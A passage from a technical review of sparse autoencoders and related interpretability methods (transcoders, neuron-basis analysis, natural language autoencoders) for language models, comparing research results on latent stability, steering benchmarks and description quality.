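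Hindupur and colleagues confirmed both weaknesses on artificial clusters of points. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored a perfect F1 of 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but no more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. In another test, with five clusters spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. An SAE with k = 32 would therefore reach 80% on the three clusters with the fewest dimensions but not on the other two.

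Hindupur and colleagues also built SpaDE, an SAE whose latents respond to how close a state is to a stored point. It scored 1 on the clusters that ReLU had separated and on those it had not. But SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and they tested it mainly on concepts that exclude each other. Concepts can also occur together, as when a sentence about a river is in the past tense. They don't claim SpaDE is the best design, and they expect different data to need different SAEs.

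Real concepts can have more complicated shapes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied manifolds, here meaning smooth curves and surfaces in the space of hidden states. Besides the circle of weekdays, they found that colours in Llama 3.1 8B lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. When they gradually moved a hidden state from the average position of "Wednesday" to that of "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

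An SAE can represent such a curve in two tidy ways. A small group of latents can fire for the whole curve, with their strengths giving the position on it, or each latent can cover one stretch, such as a single weekday. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs mostly do a mix of the two, which they call dilution. Many overlapping latents cover the same curve, some broadly and some narrowly, so naming each latent separately gives little idea of the whole curve. To find these groups, they looked for latents that fire together, or avoid firing together, more than chance would predict.

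Curves could also explain seed dependence. If a concept is spread evenly around a circle, an SAE can cover it with three latents 120 degrees apart, because two neighbouring latents can reconstruct any point between them exactly. Three latents rotated by 60 degrees would work just as well, but each would be 60 degrees from its nearest old one, a cosine similarity of 0.5. None of them would count as a match, even though both SAEs have found the same circle.

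Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of ambiguity in GPT-2. The individual directions of unstable latents rarely reappeared from seed to seed, but the subspace they covered together was largely the same. They saw the same pattern with artificial features they had planted in a low-dimensional subspace. In GPT-2, though, the shared subspace was large, with an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable latents, so training runs could share it and still learn quite different concepts.

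### Disputes about matching and disputes about facts

The reported rates of agreement range from 30% to 75%, but they measure different things:

| Study | What differed | Standard for a match | Latents with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | Same partner for encoder and decoder, both similarities at least 0.7 | 42% in Pythia-160M, 30% in Llama 3 8B |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Seed | Any latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 | About 75% on average in GPT-2 |
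| Leask and colleagues | Size, from larger to smaller | Any latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 | 57% of 1,536 latents |
| Peng and colleagues | Size, from smaller to larger | One-to-one, decoder similarity of at least 0.7 | About 70% of 4,096 latents |

Much of the apparent conflict between Leask and colleagues and Peng and colleagues comes from comparing small and large SAEs in opposite directions. If 73% of the latents in the small Gemini SAE persist in the one with 131,072, those latents number about 3,000 and make up 2% of the larger SAE. Most of a small SAE's latents can therefore persist in a larger one even if the small SAE is incomplete, as Leask and colleagues found small SAEs can be.

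Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow, because the fraction of features they share falls. This is compatible with the recovery principle, which guarantees only that the number of recovered features grows. That number can rise while its share of the dictionary falls.

The pairing method explains little of the gap between the two seed studies. Both teams tried pairing latents one-to-one and matching each latent to its nearest counterpart, and the choice barely changed their results. Differences in model and SAE size are a more likely cause, although Paulo and Belrose's extra requirement on the encoder may contribute.

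The 0.7 threshold has more effect on what counts as "the same latent". When two directions only just reach it, one accounts for about half of the other's squared length. A stricter threshold would lower every figure in the table. Comparing when latents fire, instead of their directions, gives somewhat different results, with 60% of the small SAE's latents persisting for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

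People also have to decide how specific their concepts should be. Zhang and Wang define a good dictionary as one with exactly one latent for each concept in a given set, at a stated level of detail. No experiment can determine whether "pet" or "dog" is the right level for a reader, although experiments can show which of them an SAE learns.

Other disagreements are factual, such as whether broad latents return in large SAEs for token-level hidden states, as they did for embeddings. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse as SAEs grew to 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Peng and colleagues would expect broad latents to recover with more latents and a suitable L0. Training SAEs on hidden states while increasing the number of latents and L0 together would test this.

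Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between runs fell when more latents could fire, which counts against the idea that seed dependence comes from too low an L0. But this doesn't show that the lower L0 was right, because separate runs can agree on a wrong answer. In the earlier example of an SAE with one latent for both bodies of water and the Danube, the best latent is a mixture of the two, and every successful run would find it.

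Whether curved concepts are units in their own right is also a factual question, at least in part. Bhalla and colleagues treat them as units. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary features can produce curves if they tend to fire together, and they reconstructed the curves for dates and colours from small sets of latents. Both descriptions fit the same hidden states, so to choose between them, researchers would have to find out whether later layers respond to positions on the curve or to the separate latents.

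## Changing the concepts and watching the model

A latent can track a concept accurately even if the language model never uses that concept, as experiments on networks with random weights showed. To find out whether a model uses the concept, researchers change the latent's strength while the model runs and see how the output changes.

Suppose latent i fires at strength z_i, and researchers want the strength to be a. They replace the hidden state h with

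h′ = h + (a − z_i) d_i,

where d_i is the latent's direction. Everything else in the hidden state stays the same, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The common interventions differ only in the choice of a:

- Ablation removes the latent by setting a to 0.
- Steering sets a to a high value. A simpler version adds a fixed multiple of the direction, h′ = h + αd_i, whatever the latent's strength was.
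- Interchange sets a to the strength that the latent has on another input.

If a "body of water" latent has strength 3 on "river", ablating it subtracts 3d_i from the hidden state, steering it to 10 adds 7d_i, and replacing its strength with the value from another text, where it is 1, subtracts 2d_i.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

Most values that a researcher could choose for a never occur on any real input, so the model's reaction to them may say little about its normal behaviour. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, therefore built their benchmark on interchange. To test whether some latents represent a city's country separately from its language, they would proceed as follows:

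1. Run the model on a text about Tokyo and record the strengths of the latents chosen for "country".
2. Run it on a prompt that asks which country Paris is in, and give those latents their Tokyo strengths at the last token of "Paris". The answer should change from "France" to "Japan".
3. Make the same swap in the prompt "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

The cause score is the share of prompts like the one in step 2 where the answer changes as intended. The isolation score is the share of prompts like the one in step 3 where the answer stays the same, averaged over the city's other attributes, such as its continent and time zone. The overall score is the average of the two. If a swap changes 60% of the country answers and preserves 80% of the others, it scores 70%.

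Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents and used labelled data to pick the latents for each attribute. The SAE scored 48.6% on entities missing from the training data and 46.8% on new prompts, slightly below the roughly 50% scored by an edit that does nothing. The best method scored 60.1% and 65.6% on the same two tests, but it was trained on labelled examples of the edits, with one objective for changing the intended attribute and another for preserving the rest.

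Part of the SAE's low score comes from reconstruction error. The team passed the edited reconstruction to the model instead of adding the change to the original hidden state, so an answer could change even when the edit itself was harmless.

Later SAEs have scored higher, although SAEs with largely random directions did about as well. The number of latents swapped also matters. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used SAEBench's version of the test, which learns from labelled swaps which latents to exchange. For a city's country, it selected 2,828 of the roughly 65,000 latents in a TopK SAE and 12,900 in a ReLU SAE. We should expect many latents, because "country" covers every country in the world, but successfully swapping thousands of them doesn't confirm the name of any one.

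Country and language were also among the hardest attributes to separate. All five supervised methods in Huang and colleagues' comparison had trouble with this pair, although language and continent could be separated. If a model infers a city's language from its country, no edit can change the country without changing the language, so a low score may reflect how the model stores facts. However, *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that includes the country, continent and language of cities, reports that methods can generally separate these attributes.

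### Steering compared with simpler methods

In a steering test, the model has to write fluent text about the chosen concept while still doing what the user asked. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on this task and on detecting concepts in text. It used two layers from each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the public descriptions of Gemma Scope latents.

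For each concept, a language model wrote 72 training examples that express it, and another 72 came from ordinary responses without it. The detection test also included harder negatives, in which a related word appears in a different sense. For steering, the team gave each model ten everyday instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to test it.

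A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for concept, instruction-following and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. A response that only repeats the word "river" therefore scores 0, even if it clearly expresses the concept.

The table shows averages over the four layers. Detection scores are AUCs.

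| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks from labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the average hidden states with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
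| SAE latent that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Latents chosen by their matching descriptions ranked ninth of 12 methods in detection and seventh of 12 in steering. Wu and colleagues attribute these rankings partly to the descriptions, which often name particular words and miss more abstract concepts. The detection results support this explanation, because using labelled examples to choose the latent raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. The detection test was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

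Better descriptions might not improve steering, because a direction that detects a concept well in a hidden state may work poorly for adding the concept to it. The latent that best detected a concept steered slightly worse than the one with the matching description, and the linear probe was among the best detectors and the worst at steering.

### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that researchers had been steering with the wrong latents. They use the logit lens, which passes a latent's direction through the model's final step and lists the tokens that the direction makes most likely. From the top 20 tokens, they compute two scores for each latent.

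The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on its list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and greatly strengthen the latent. They then take the highest-ranked token on the list and calculate

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability.

The output score is how much the edit raises this value. If strengthening a latent makes "hair" the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8.

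One latent from layer 22 of the model has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. At a suitable strength, it made the model continue "She saw" into a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, the model only repeated "hair". A latent from layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. At a high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

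The second latent's name is arguably right, although a steering test would count the latent as a failure. The model's output changed as if the word that the latent detects had just appeared in the input. The latent carries information about the input, and later layers use it to predict what usually follows that word.

Few latents scored high on both measures. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, latents in the first half of the layers typically had high input scores, and those in the last third typically had high output scores. Latents in the layers between scored low on both. The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, but many latents there had clear token lists and high input scores.

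Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B and kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues' run without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, latents with high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

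They report an improvement of two to three times by comparing their selected latents with Wu and colleagues' figures. Compared with their own run of the unselected latents, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain why their unselected latents scored higher than Wu and colleagues' figures. Selection also drops the concepts whose latents have low output scores, so the higher average doesn't help anyone who needs to steer towards one of those concepts. The figures for LoRA and prompting cover every concept.

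In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the names instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag with latents that fire often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They discarded rare tags and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these latents scored close to LoRA on AxBench, but still below prompting.

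When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output scores, performance fell only modestly. Latents that closely matched a topic in the input therefore often produced that topic in the output, contrary to what AxBench's results for label-selected latents suggest. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues needed a latent for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the best matches and ignore the rest. Their result is good evidence that some latents have names that fit both the inputs that activate them and their effects on the output, but it doesn't show how common such latents are.

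Steering can use more than one latent. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that using only the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour steers the model less well than is possible. Latents whose directions were close to a probe's direction steered about equally well, as one would expect if the SAE had split one concept across several latents.

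### Whether interpretable SAEs steer better

If names describe what latents do, SAEs with more interpretable latents should steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* on 90 SAEs with 16,000 latents each. The SAEs covered three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five designs and six levels of sparsity, with an L0 from about 50 to 820. The researchers scored interpretability with a detection test on 1,000 latents per SAE, and steering with AxBench's procedure on 100 of those latents and their descriptions.

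They measured agreement with Kendall's τ over all 4,005 pairs of SAEs. Without ties, τ is the share of pairs where the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share where it steers worse. It was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Some agreement is unsurprising, because a bad description lowers both scores.

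The relationship varied with sparsity and was clearest at an L0 of about 50, where τ was 0.54. At L0s of 520 and 820, τ was slightly negative but not significantly different from zero.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by their effect on the output, using a measure of their own. They strengthen one latent and record how much the probability of the most likely next token changes, in either direction. Unlike the output score, this needs no list of expected tokens. Average steering scores rose for all three models:

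| | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selection by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selection by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports a 52.52% advantage over the output score, but this appears to be the difference between two average gains over unselected latents, 128% and 75%. The scores in the table are 13% to 41% higher than those for the output score. Wang and colleagues also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the best, which may have raised the scores somewhat.

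After this selection, τ fell to 0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.22, so an SAE's interpretability score no longer helped to predict how well its selected latents would steer. However, this result comes from comparing whole SAEs. The interpretability score still described each SAE in general, while the steering score came from a selected few of its latents. Within one SAE, latents with better descriptions may still steer better.

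### What makes a latent fire and what it does

The pipelines that name latents mostly use the texts that activate them, so the names describe what the latents respond to. On the output side, a latent's meaning is its effect on the model's predictions. The two can differ because later layers process whatever the latent adds. Bricken and colleagues could predict a latent's effect from its input description fairly well, perhaps because their language model had only one layer and so did little further processing.

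*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes describing latents by their effects on the output, for example by the tokens that a latent's direction promotes. It tests whether each description predicts which texts activate the latent and whether it predicts what the latent does to the output. Combinations of input-based and output-based descriptions did best on both tests. The output-based ones were often more abstract, and sometimes the two together gave a meaning that neither had alone. For the latent that fires on "primary" and promotes "school", a reader would learn more from a combined description than from either word.

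A list of favoured tokens describes a latent accurately only if the latent has roughly the same effect every time. Hoang and colleagues tested this in SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They distinguish value-like latents, which carry a piece of information such as a city's country, from pointer-like latents, which support an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

They took the value-like latents from the country test. To find pointer-like ones, they used four tasks whose answers depend on the prompt. In one, the prompt contains a random sequence of words followed by a target word, then repeats the sequence, and the model must supply the target. They selected latents that fired just before the answer in at least 90% of a task's examples and in nearly all of its prompt templates. This gave 4 to 78 latents for each pairing of task and SAE.

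Ablation showed that the model depends on these latents. In a task where the model has to find the label assigned to certain words, removing nine latents of a TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, removing the selected latents hurt performance more than removing such controls. These results don't prove that each latent carries out the operation, since some might only respond to the format of the prompt.

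To compare a latent's effects, Hoang and colleagues removed it in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the model's score for every token in the vocabulary changed:

Δ = (scores with the latent removed) − (scores with the latent kept).

Both runs used the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction error could not explain the difference. Removing the concept always subtracts a multiple of the same direction from the hidden state, but the later layers can turn that subtraction into different changes in the output.

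Consistent effects were rare. Of 239 pointer-like cases, three changed the scores in one consistent direction, and another three changed them within a few directions. The rest had diffuse effects or fitted no defined pattern. Of the 10,632 value-like latents with enough data, 25 had a single consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects that stayed within a few directions or varied in only a few ways around an average.

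We should expect the effect of a latent that represents an operation to vary between prompts. A latent that helps to copy a word has to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. A list of its output tokens would look incoherent, but "copies the word that followed last time" could still be an accurate name. The results for value-like latents are more of a problem for steering, because we might expect a latent for France to favour much the same words each time. But the test is demanding because it compares changes across the whole vocabulary, and an effect can vary in detail while its main consequence stays the same.

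### What a successful edit leaves open

Any direction will change a model's behaviour if researchers push far enough along it. Suppose a latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with one of the model's features, f. A push of length 1.67 along the latent's direction moves the state by 1.67 × 0.6 = 1 along f, the same as a push of length 1 along f would. It also moves the state by 1.33 perpendicular to f. With a similarity of 0.02, typical of a random direction in Gemma-2-2B, moving the state by 1 along f takes a push of length 50, nearly all of it perpendicular to f.

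A latent can therefore steer towards a concept even when its direction is wrong, and the error mainly harms the model's other behaviour. In AxBench, stronger steering reduced instruction-following for every method. Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend SAEs, still call steering "*controlled* damage". In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic made Claude talk constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge by setting a latent far above the values it reaches on ordinary text. Such results show that the model can respond to a direction, but not that it normally relies on that direction.

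Ablation and interchange are better evidence of how the model normally uses a concept because they stay closer to strengths that really occur. They can still miss a concept the model uses. If an SAE has split a concept between several latents, removing one may change little because the others still supply it. Removing them all at once avoids this problem, but the result then supports a claim about the group rather than about any one latent's name.

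Judging the size of an effect requires control edits. In the copying task, removing five selected latents of a ReLU SAE lowered accuracy from 100% to 95.7%. Removing five similarly active latents as a control lowered it to 98.3% on average, so 1.7 of the 4.3 percentage points lost probably did not depend on which active latents the researchers removed.

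## Comparisons with neurons and with direct translation into text

Researchers have to train a separate SAE for every layer they study, and its latents depend on the random seed, the number of latents and the L0. In 2026, several groups questioned whether SAEs are needed. Some interpreted the model's own neurons instead, while others trained language models to turn hidden states directly into English.

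### Reading the model's own neurons

"Neuron" here means a unit inside a layer's MLP, not a single position of the hidden state. It works much like a latent. Its input weights determine when it fires, and it then adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state, multiplied by its activation. An MLP with n neurons adds

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is its vector. An SAE's reconstruction has the same form, but this sum is exact, and it is part of the model's own computation. The open question is coherence, because in the 2023 comparisons latents were much easier to describe than neurons.

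In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata disputed that neurons are hard to read. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

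His clearest evidence comes from image networks. When he first studied Inception v1, almost no neurons in its last layer made sense. He then retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller networks, neurons stood for broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. Under superposition, we would instead expect smaller networks to pack unrelated concepts together.

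Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures in language models developed from a single meaning. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This may explain how the neuron came to have several meanings, but a reader who sees it fire still can't tell which one is present. The 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and how broad a single job can be. Cammarata acknowledges this and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

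Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of the many small MLPs, or experts, in a layer. The team reports three main results:

- Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.0, that would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%.
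- Given a neuron's description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron fires in a passage, when the other passages were random text.
- The judge also predicted strong activations token by token. When the team silenced a neuron and put the predicted activations in its place, this undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo.

The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because random text is an easy contrast for neurons, just as it is for latents. The 73% is better evidence, because it measures the description's effect on the model's own predictions. It covers only strong activations, but Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile of their range or below the 3rd. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

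*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply published within weeks, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That is about 4,600 neurons in each of the largest model's 62 layers, compared with a target of 10 to 150 active latents for the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2. The SAEs' lists leave more out, but they are short enough for a person to read.

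The reply also points out that Goodfire's 92.2% excludes a shared expert, which processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models sort tokens between experts. inneratom-ai had not yet tested this on Goodfire's model.

### What each neuron contributes

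In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. They read each neuron's vector with the J-lens, a tool that shows which concepts a model is representing partway through its layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The lens is a fixed linear map for each layer, computed by averaging the model's derivatives over many positions in text.

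One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" to the output both times, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author, which connects inputs that otherwise seem unrelated. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. By moving outputs between layers, they also found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

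The words "at once" make this claim weaker than monosemanticity, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. A single fact also usually depends on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

In a second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. In detection, neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels, much as latents do. In steering, they did about as well as trained methods.

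These neuron studies don't report an SAE's score on the same tests as their headline figures. The figures are good evidence that researchers underestimated neurons, but they don't establish that neurons are easier to understand than latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as an SAE's latents. They used this result to trace how neurons work together to produce an output. Sparsity concerns how few units are needed, though, and those units may still be hard to name.

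### Where superposition may remain

Good descriptions of neurons would not rule out superposition in the hidden state. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the hidden state but not among the neurons, mainly because the hidden state needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

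The two places also differ in how the network treats individual numbers. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives single neurons a special status. The network does nothing similar to single positions of the hidden state. But *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that similar responses recur at individual positions in independently trained language models, so these positions are not completely arbitrary.

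The best recent evidence for superposition inside MLPs comes from a model built to have interpretable neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP fire on a token. In a detection test on 100 neurons, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, the model averaged 0.866. An ordinary model with the same loss scored 0.605, and one with the same number of neurons but no limit on how many could fire scored 0.667.

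The team then trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons. This shows how compression can produce superposition, but the dense MLP had to imitate a calculation that was already divided into 8,192 specialised parts. A network trained from scratch could learn broader concepts instead, as Cammarata's image networks did. The low scores of the ordinary models are harder to dismiss, because those models were not trained to imitate another network. However, they are far smaller than Qwen3-32B, and neurons may become easier to describe in larger models.

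Even if every neuron represented a single concept, neurons would be an awkward replacement for an SAE on the full hidden state. The translation would have to list the active neurons of every earlier layer, and it would need some other way to describe what attention added.

### Transcoders and SAEs on the same test

Transcoders are a compromise between neurons and SAEs. They learn a dictionary, as SAEs do, but they model what the neurons compute by predicting an MLP's output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted to trace how one feature leads to another. This was difficult with SAE latents because each latent usually combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

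Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared the two methods on the same models and data. They also introduced the skip transcoder,

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂,

where x is the MLP's input. The extra term W_skip x handles whatever part of the MLP's behaviour is linear, so the latents only have to account for the rest. Llama 3.1 70B described and scored about 500 latents from each dictionary, or 50 for the simulation test. The first number in each cell below is for the SAE and the second for the skip transcoder, both with 32 active latents:

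| Language model | Detection (%) | Fuzzing (%) | Rise in loss (%) | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2 / 80.9 | 74.6 / 86.4 | 1.10 / 0.73 | 0.28 / 0.47 |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7 / 83.8 | 78.4 / 89.5 | 0.49 / 0.43 | 0.35 / 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7 / 79.4 | 77.2 / 85.7 | 1.50 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8 / 79.6 | 80.5 / 84.6 | 1.60 / 0.53 | 0.35 / 0.44 |

The skip transcoder did better in every comparison, and this result is more trustworthy than a comparison between papers because the scores came from the same pipeline. Its lead in fuzzing fell from 12 points on the smallest model to 4 on Gemma 2 2B, although the dictionaries also differed in size. A plain transcoder for Pythia-160M was nearly as interpretable as the skip version but raised the loss by 1.23%, more than the SAE did. SAEs and skip transcoders scored about the same on sparse probing and absorption.

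The SAEs in this study worked on MLP outputs, so the results don't show that transcoders would beat SAEs on the full hidden state. The skip term also leaves the translation incomplete, because it carries part of the output without any latents that could be named.

Korznikov and colleagues checked both methods against their model's known neurons. Given the right number of latents and the right L0, a transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the closest true vectors, compared with 0.465 for an SAE. The test favours the transcoder, which could in principle copy the sparse MLP because the two have almost exactly the same form. The SAE's low score is still informative because it had to separate 8,192 directions in a 256-dimensional space, which is as crowded as in the planted test, where most SAEs recovered under a tenth of the features.

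### From hidden state to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May. It uses two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer turns a hidden state into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a hidden state. Training has four steps:

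1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at random points and writes short summaries of what a language model would need to know to continue them. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the hidden states at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This preparation gives an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4.
2. The verbalizer receives a new hidden state h in place of a word and writes a description z of four or five short passages.
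3. The reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ. Training adjusts it to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².
4. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. Descriptions that lead to a smaller error become more likely, while a penalty keeps the writing close to the style it learned in step 1.

For "river" in the ferry sentence, the verbalizer might describe a narrative about a boat crossing and predict that a time or place comes next. If "boat crossing" helps the reconstructor, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write such phrases, without anyone having to label what the hidden state contains.

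The finished NLAs, for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 0.65, but the models differ and the NLAs first scale every hidden state to length 1, so the figures are only loosely comparable. The methods differ more in other ways:

| | SAE | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Learned without labels | A dictionary of directions | How to describe a hidden state, after a start from Claude's summaries |
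| Output | Numbered latents with strengths, which someone has to name | Short passages of English |
| Usual checks | Whether names predict firing, and what edits do | Reconstruction, comparison with the input text, and what edits to the text do |
| Cost of reading one state | One pass through a small encoder | About 500 tokens written by a full language model |

At that rate, reading a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical. Training also takes a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning stage for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

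### What the descriptions get right and wrong

The reconstruction objective doesn't require readable English. The two copies could develop a private code, or the verbalizer could quote the input. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished NLAs for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

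On five tests with known answers, such as a user's occupation, the descriptions became more informative during training. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Opus 4.6. The descriptions also contained many false claims about the input, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. For example, the verbalizer described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle that did not appear in it. Claims about themes were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

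Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims in an NLA's descriptions for Qwen3-8B by adding a short final training phase in which a judge rewarded true statements and penalized false ones. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague. They also found that longer training can make an NLA's descriptions less useful for identifying when a book was written or which technique the model was using on a maths problem, even as reconstruction keeps improving.

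In the same study, Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and a book's period from NLA descriptions of its own hidden states than from the text itself. This comparison is a more demanding test than most of the original ones, which a language model could pass by reading the input. The advantage may not extend to stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

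### Use in audits

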